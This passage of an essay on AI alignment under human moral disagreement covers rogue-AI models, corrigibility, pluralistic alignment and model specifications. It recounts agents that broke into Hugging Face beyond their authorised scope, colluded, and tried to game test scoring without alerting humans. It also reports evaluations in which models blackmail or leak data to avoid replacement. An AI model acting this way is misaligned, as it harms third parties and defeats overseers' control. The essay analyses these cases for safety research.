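He lists four things that influence whether an AI goes rogue: how much it wants the power, how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how averse it is to the act itself. A simple way to combine them is to say that it goes rogue if

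p × G − (1 − p) × L > R

where p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain compared with its best permitted option, L is what it would lose by failing, and R is its aversion to the act. Suppose G is 100 and L is 50. With a 10% chance of success, the left side is −35, so even an AI with no moral aversion would behave. With a 50% chance it is 25, and with a 99% chance it is 98.5. As an AI becomes more capable, or the security around it gets weaker, more depends on its aversion to the act. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as shape what it wants, and he is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability.

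### Shared rules with disputed exceptions

People who share a rule often disagree about when to break it. Most people think lying is wrong, but some would lie to comfort a dying relative. Most oppose coercion, yet many accept quarantine during an epidemic, and a revolutionary may accept much more. People who seize power seldom reject the rule against it, and usually say that an emergency left them no choice. Human text contains many such justifications, some of them persuasive.

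Curry and colleagues found 18 further cases in which their seven values conflicted, half of them between family and group. In their view, people condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation. This is why people condemn thieves who loyally help each other rob a bank, and approve of an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime. But this test offers little reassurance about a powerful AI, because an AI that planned to take over the world and end all wars could describe its plan as the largest act of cooperation in history.

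One reply is that an AI does not have to decide which human exceptions are justified. A bank can forbid its night guard from ever opening the vault alone, even though a good reason to do so might come up one day. Developers could likewise train an AI to refuse to seize power even when a thoughtful person might make an exception. The refusal would occasionally be a mistake, but one wrong exception could be much worse. People on opposite sides of most moral disputes could accept this policy, since each side has reason to fear an AI that makes exceptions for the other.

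Under the policy, somebody still has to decide how much the refusal should weigh against everything else. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea. If an AI gave infinite weight to never contributing to a pandemic, it could not answer a student's question about viruses, because any answer might help the wrong person. With a finite weight, an attractive enough goal could outweigh the prohibition. Reasonable people disagree about how much usefulness to give up for how much safety, though less sharply than they disagree about abortion.

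A harder problem is that an AI can obey a general's instructions to help overthrow an elected government without going rogue in Carlsmith's sense. To prevent this, developers would also have to teach it to refuse some instructions, and people have never agreed on when conscience should override orders. Nearly everyone would want an AI to refuse to help a tyrant, but they may disagree about who is a tyrant.

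### Shared values at extremes

Two people can agree about nearly every choice they face and still want very different futures. Suppose Ann and Ben both value happiness and freedom. Ann thinks neither is worth anything without the other, so she multiplies the two. Ben adds them, with a weight of 0.51 on happiness and 0.49 on freedom. In a poor and unfree country, Ann and Ben would both welcome any reform that increased happiness or freedom.

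Now suppose that a powerful AI has 100 units to divide between happiness and freedom. Ann most prefers 50 of each, which scores 2,500 on her scale. Ben slightly prefers 100 units of happiness and no freedom, which scores 51 on his scale, compared with 50 for the even division. Ben's choice scores 0 on Ann's scale, so an AI that maximised Ben's values would destroy everything Ann cares about for a 2% improvement by Ben's standards.

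Carlsmith accepts this kind of argument about AI systems that optimise the long-term future very hard, and notes that it also applies to differences between humans. Small biases in such a system would matter a great deal, including any that resembled the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers.

He replies that a refusal works more like a filter than a goal. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph takes a less exact idea of cats than producing the most catlike image possible. Two people, Bob and Sally, might disagree about whether an act in a bizarre hypothetical is honest but agree about almost every real case. If Sally would be honest in some unfamiliar situation, Bob's slightly different idea of honesty is no reason to expect him to lie there. An AI with an odd concept of "seizing power" could be safe for the same reason, if its concept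 matches ours in the situations it meets.

This seems right for an AI that isn't looking for a way around the rule. But an AI that strongly pursues a goal will search for actions that its rule doesn't quite forbid, which Carlsmith calls the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. If it may not lie, it might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. The more options it searches through, the more likely it is to find one that we would count as breaking the rule but it would not. Carlsmith says he has not seen a good argument that slightly wrong refusals would usually fail catastrophically, and he treats the question as open. Researchers could make progress by training a model to refuse a kind of act in some settings, then rewarding it in other settings for a goal that the act would serve.

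### Disagreement about extinction

People also disagree about whether human extinction would be bad. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), 66% to 70% of people in two American surveys and one Chinese survey said that human extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 6.5% and 9.1% said it would be good, and 21% to 27% said neither. The samples were small, but the three surveys had similar results. In an earlier American survey, 78% of people called extinction bad.

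That earlier survey comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, who also asked how extinction compares with other disasters. They described three outcomes, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the second and third think extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members. The table shows how many chose that answer under each description the researchers used.

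| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to think first of those who would die, and the smaller catastrophe would kill nearly as many. Their answers also depend on how good they expect the future to be, which is partly a factual question.

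How much caution is worthwhile depends heavily on whether future generations count. Suppose a safety measure reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, the measure saves 8,000 lives on average. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. If they count too, the same measure saves about 10 billion lives on average. An AI advising a government on whether to delay a risky technology could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which lives it counted, even if it made no factual mistakes.

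The public has no settled view for a language model to copy on how much priority to give extinction risk. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of Americans in one survey agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. In another survey, Americans ranked it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

These disagreements threaten the minimal target less than they seem to. Coleman and colleagues asked whether an outcome would be bad, not whether anyone may bring it about. Antinatalists, who think it is wrong to create new people, may welcome humanity dying out because nobody has children, but they can still consistently condemn killing anyone. Somebody who sees extinction as only slightly worse than the death of 80% of humanity still has an overwhelming reason to prevent both. A refusal to kill therefore has much wider support than any particular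 theory of why extinction matters.

But such a refusal does not cover ways of losing the future in which nobody dies violently. People might gradually hand over their work, their governments and eventually the world to AI systems. Some would consider capable machines worthy successors to humanity, while others would see the handover as the catastrophe that safety research was supposed to prevent. People therefore have to decide what would count as this sort of catastrophe in order to avoid it. Which view is right may depend on whether those machines can have experiences that matter morally, which people also disagree about. If they can, deleting one might wrong it, but if they can't, a world that contained only machines would have nobody left to benefit.

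### Duties without a human precedent

Developers want AI systems to accept being switched off or retrained. As Carlsmith points out, people generally resist the nearest human equivalents, death and brainwashing, and human literature mostly portrays this resistance as admirable. A model that learned its values by imitating people might therefore learn to resist shutdown and retraining.

A president who loses an election hands over power to someone with different values, and a patient may sign a document that tells doctors when to stop treatment. These are partial precedents, because the president can run again and the patient has chosen for herself. An AI differs from both because developers can pause it, copy it or restore it from an earlier version, so it isn't clear which of these events, if any, resembles a death.

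Developers can partly make up for the missing precedents by writing new ones. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, small models trained on stories about well-behaved AI chose fewer misaligned actions. A duty with no human history may even be easier to teach in one respect, because the corpus does not contain centuries of argument over it. Carlsmith adds that developers could ask an AI to behave "corrigibly", meaning to accept correction, instead of listing every forbidden act. A model that has learned the general idea might apply it to cases nobody listed.

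He is less sure that a very capable mind would go along with this. He worries that intelligent, self-aware systems may tend strongly to pursue their own ends, so that training one to accept any correction would be a constant struggle. If so, the difficulty would come from how capable agents work rather than from disagreement in their training text.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

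An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

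The agents did not need the attack to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. They did not submit the codes because they believed a scoring program would read their records and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

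METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons is a position in a moral dispute. The agents also knew the rule they were breaking. METR found that they often described their actions as unintended, and found no case of an agent concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

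A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

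The best reading of this evidence is that the agents knew the norm but pursued the task anyway. In the formula above, they had some aversion to the act, but too little to outweigh the expected gain. Neither better knowledge of human values nor more agreement among humans would obviously have helped, since hardly anyone thinks a difficult test justifies breaking into another company's computers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) similarly treats the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives.

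The agents followed much of the consensus core among themselves, but this did not protect Hugging Face. They shared discoveries, kept promises, deferred to coordinators and mostly respected each other's claims to shared files. METR noticed no free-riding. Some agents risked or gave up their own success to help the rest, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Curry and colleagues would recognise most of this as cooperative behaviour, but the victims were outside the group. This is only an analogy, since one researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, which could explain their behaviour without any lesson from human morality. Still, it shows why a shared rule about helping one's group is a poor safeguard unless the group includes everyone.

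Some agents also volunteered to let their own runs fail permanently, which is some evidence against the worry that agents will resist shutdown in order to survive. But they did so to help other agents that had asked or pressured them, so we can infer little from it about whether they would stop when a human told them to.

METR's evidence about causes is limited. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, the investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. Several commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, thought these restrictions were far too tight. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and they found that it often adopted the attackers'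 point of view. An agent's written reasons may differ from its actual reasons for acting.

At least four explanations fit what METR saw: training that rewarded success too strongly, a test full of impossible tasks, training in teamwork, and the example of other agents, which had a large effect on cheating in Vaid's experiments. Researchers could separate them by rerunning the test with only solvable tasks, without the message board, or with a reminder of the rule. In July, shortly before its own investigation began, METR called for companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

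Later models will also learn from accounts of the attack, which describe in unusual detail how agents that knew a rule broke it together. One LessWrong reader wanted to name and honour the agent that refused, as an example for future models. Another thought the effect would be negligible compared with that of almost any decision by a researcher at a leading AI company.

### Breaking a shared rule and enforcing a disputed one

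An AI could cause a catastrophe by breaking a rule that nearly everyone accepts, as the Hugging Face agents did on a small scale, or by faithfully acting on values that much of humanity rejects. Moral disagreement has little to do with the danger of rule-breaking, which depends on how strongly the AI holds to the rule, what it can gain by breaking it and what it can do. Disagreement is central to the danger of an AI acting on disputed values. A system that helped governments decide how much extinction risk to accept, or whether machines should inherit the world, could do exactly what its developers intended and still impose one group's answer on everyone else.

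Measures against one danger can make the other worse. An AI that always obeys is less likely to attack a stranger's servers on its own initiative, but more useful to a would-be dictator. An AI that refuses orders on moral grounds could hinder the dictator, but it needs some freedom to act on its own moral judgment, which it may also use on questions where people disagree. Developers can limit this conflict by letting an AI refuse to take part but not letting it intervene. An AI that refuses to help with a coup leaves the decision to other people, whereas one that tried to stop the coup by force would have to take some power itself.

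## Choosing among conflicting values on purpose

If developers do nothing about a moral dispute, their assistant's answers will depend on the balance of views in the training text and on whatever views the example answers happened to contain. Developers can instead decide what the assistant should do when people disagree, write the decision down and train the assistant to follow it.

### Three ways to handle a disputed question

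*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three goals a developer could choose. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of policies the public finds acceptable), means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whatever perspective someone asks for. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as members of a chosen population give it, which amounts to frequency matching with that population instead of the corpus.

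Suppose a user asks whether abortion is morally wrong. An assistant built for Overton pluralism would explain in a single answer why some people think a human life has full moral worth from conception, why others think that worth develops during pregnancy or that a woman's right to decide about her own body comes first, and why many say it depends on the case. A steerable assistant instructed to follow Catholic teaching would argue that abortion is wrong and apply the same teaching to a later question about discarding embryos. A distributional assistant would give one opinion per answer. If it copied the shares in Pew Research Center's survey, it would call abortion morally unacceptable in 47 of every 100 answers with Americans as the reference population, 93 with Indonesians and 5 with Swedes.

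The Overton answer also depends on which population is polled. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if large parts of the population agree with it. They suggest developers could poll people and set a minimum level of support. With a 10% minimum and no other test, a poll of Americans would keep both sides of the abortion debate. A poll of Swedes would exclude the view that abortion is wrong, and a poll of Indonesians would exclude every view except that one, since at most 7% of Indonesian adults gave any other answer.

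*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that developers state how the model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success, whether a whole population's, a country's or a subgroup's. It also suggests research on presenting the range of views within a group. A user who asked what Catholics think about abortion would then learn that many of them disagree with their church.

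Presenting every view can give a fringe opinion the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but they note that models struggle with this. People also tend to prefer assertive answers, so ordinary preference training may discourage balanced ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give balanced answers. An earlier method needed models for particular communities and another model to merge their answers.

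With steerable pluralism, somebody has to decide which perspectives the assistant will refuse to adopt, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. A model can also make the right decisions without closely following the policy behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models with organisations' decision policies. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed the policy made about equally accurate decisions. A model that matched only the decisions could go wrong in an unusual case.

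Distributional pluralism is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for it, but it works badly for advice. The assistant would often repeat common opinions, even harmful ones, and a product with users in every country has no obvious population to copy.

An assistant can't pursue all these aims at once. Few people answer a pollster by setting out every side, so an assistant that always does this can't match a population's answers. Presenting the range of views also works only when someone will read the answer. An AI agent moderating a forum, for example, has to either delete a post that calls abortion murder or leave it up.

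### Written principles

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Developers can use such a document to write and select example answers for SFT. They can also have an AI model judge which of two answers fits the document better, and train on its judgments instead of human raters' choices. Anthropic introduced this kind of AI judging in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. People still disagree about values, but developers choose among those values in a text that outsiders can read and criticise, instead of leaving the choice to thousands of anonymous comparisons.

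*Living constitutions* (2026) compares Claude's first constitution with its current one. The first was a fixed collection of principles from authoritative sources, which researchers used to direct an AI judge. The current one, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, addresses Claude itself, favors good judgment over rigid rules, and gives an argument for every value and rule. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec combines background values with explicit rules and has changed substantially since the first version in 2024.

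Explicit rules make it easier to tell whether a model has obeyed. Explanations are meant to help a model understand why a rule exists, so that it can work out what to do in cases no rule covers.

### Training on reasons as well as answers

Example answers often leave it unclear which value they illustrate. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie, for instance, might favour affordable things, favour American things, or just like cream cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a small Llama base model on machine-written documents about a specification. One copy's documents explained such cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant stated those preferences.

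The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect on models that were not trained on the cheese conversations, so the explanation and the examples seem to work best together.

Neutral answers to contested questions are ambiguous in the same way. An assistant that gives neutral answers about immigration may have learned to respect its users' judgment, or only to stay out of trouble. If a user asked for help with a speech for one side, an assistant that respected the user's judgment would probably help, while one that only wanted to stay out of trouble might refuse.

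Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious behaviour, using scenarios in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, took a harmful action 68% of the time. Training on documents about a specification and then on ordinary conversations that complied with it reduced the rate to 5%. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48%. A newer Qwen model did about as well without the documents after enough training on conversations with reasoning, so the documents may matter less when developers have plenty of such conversations.

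They then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second added reasons for them, and the third added enough detailed sub-rules to match the second in length. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons did more to stop a model from reinterpreting a safety rule as an excuse for harm. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted rules this way 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons.

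Anthropic had similar results with Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started with a Claude model that misbehaved in 22% of tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, reduced the rate just as much and produced a model that behaved better on a broader assessment.

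The most important step in producing those conversations was having Claude review each one against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Claude's interpretation of the constitution therefore helps determine what later models learn from it, presumably most where the text is vague.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests that they had learned what the constitution says without fully adopting its values.

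These successes are recent, and Anthropic does not treat the problem as solved. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

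Training on reasons also works whether or not the reasons are good. Nearly everyone would accept the case against blackmail, but the documents about America changed a model's values too. Documents arguing for one side of the abortion debate would probably change them too.

### Conflicts and gaps in a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that a specification fails to settle. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then used AI models to write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. In another, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds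 who shoplift, with no moral lesson.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

Three AI judges then checked five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. The table shows the results for samples of 1,000 requests. An answer fails if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

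| Requests | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests that divided the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests that divided the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five failed together more often when the answers varied more, even though a varied set might be expected to include at least one answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues examined these cases and found contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. Some of the requests may also just be harder to answer well, so a shared failure doesn't prove that the principles contradict each other.

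In other cases very different answers all passed, which means the Model Spec gave no guidance on which was better. Any two judges agreed on only about 70% of verdicts, and much of their disagreement came from reading the Model Spec's wording differently.

Mahajan and colleagues point out that when a specification leaves a choice open, the outcome depends on annotators and training algorithms. Of the twelve models, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility in such cases, while Gemini tended towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok towards efficiency. Better drafting can remove some contradictions, but no document could rank every pair of values in advance. With 3,307 values, that would take more than five million rulings, and many of them would still depend on the circumstances.

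### Asking the public

A company that writes its own specification makes these choices for everybody who uses its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried asking the public.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI should follow. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's statements through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The organisers turned the statements with broad support across the groups into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

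About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than the model trained on Anthropic's, but the two were about equally capable and had similar political leanings. The organisers left out statements that divided the groups, including ones about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty.

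OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

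OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, including new guidance on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that a participant could not see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. That may well have been wise, but it means the company made the decision with only advice from the public.

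The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The reasoning model had already been trained on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. The Model Spec is also open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could support several different rankings. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to check the changes it drew from their answers.

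Both consultations looked for what participants had in common, so neither resolved a moral dispute. OpenAI leaves disagreement among participants to future research. Asking more people would not be enough to resolve these disputes. Nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI for a study listed on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, but hopes and fears are not rules for how a model should behave, and people who already use Claude may not represent those who don't.

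### Fair principles and idealised agreement

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers need principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that they don't have to discover the true morality. He discusses several ways to find such principles. Developers could start from principles that many traditions already support, perhaps including human rights. They could ask what people would choose if nobody knew their own place in society or their own moral beliefs, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance". Or they could combine people's actual views through a vote or some other democratic process.

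Someone who didn't know whether they would turn out to oppose abortion might well choose an assistant that explains both views without advocating either. But a person who believes that abortion kills a child may see this neutrality as a moral failure, much as most people today would object to a balanced answer about slavery. Choosing an assistant this way seems fair only to people who already accept that reasonable people can disagree about abortion.

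Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where these idealised wishes agree. Under this proposal, someone who opposes a vaccine only because they wrongly think it causes autism would count as a supporter.

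Better knowledge could settle disputes that depend on facts, but it is much less clear that it would settle the rest. Professional philosophers have had more time than most of us to think about moral theory, but when David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, roughly a third favoured each of the three main families of theory, which focus on duties, consequences and virtues. The survey gives little reason to expect that ideal reasoners would agree, though it doesn't prove they would disagree, since philosophers are far from ideal reasoners.

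The result may also depend on how one idealises people. Carlsmith argued in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that different ways of improving someone's knowledge and reflection could lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about which way is right. A student who read Tolstoy and then Nietzsche might end up with different convictions than if she had read Nietzsche first.

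In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus with that of a median human. He says he would probably pick Claude's, but that the choice is close. If every starting point led to the same values, the choice would not matter.

If people's idealised wishes about abortion did not converge, Yudkowsky's proposal would give the AI no instruction on the issue. A superintelligence could perhaps leave the matter to people, but an assistant has to respond to a user who asks about it, even if only by declining to answer.

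### What data can inform and what needs a decision

Surveys and experiments can help with every step of making an assistant that handles the abortion question well, but each step also requires a judgment about what matters.

| Step | What data can show | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| List the views | Who holds each view and why | How much support or evidence makes a view reasonable |
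| Choose a population | How opinion differs between groups | Whether to follow Swedes, Indonesians or everyone |
| Combine conflicting judgments | How strongly people say they object | How much weight a few strong objections should have |
| Write the specification | Where its principles conflict | Which principle gives way |
| Train the model | How it behaves in new cases | How many failures are acceptable |

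Even a formula for combining judgments contains a moral choice. If n jurors each give an answer a rating j, Sorensen and colleagues suggest scoring the answer as

w = ((1/n) × Σ j^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

for any α from 0 upwards, except 1, which needs a separate formula. At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α rises, the lowest ratings count for more. Suppose nine of ten jurors rate a blunt answer about abortion at 0.9 and the tenth rates it at 0.1, while all ten rate a cautious answer at 0.7. At α = 0, the blunt answer wins by 0.82 to 0.70. At α = 2, it loses by 0.50 to 0.70. Recruiting more jurors would make the ratings more representative, but it would not reveal the right value of α. The jurors could vote on that as well, but somebody would first have to choose the voting rule.
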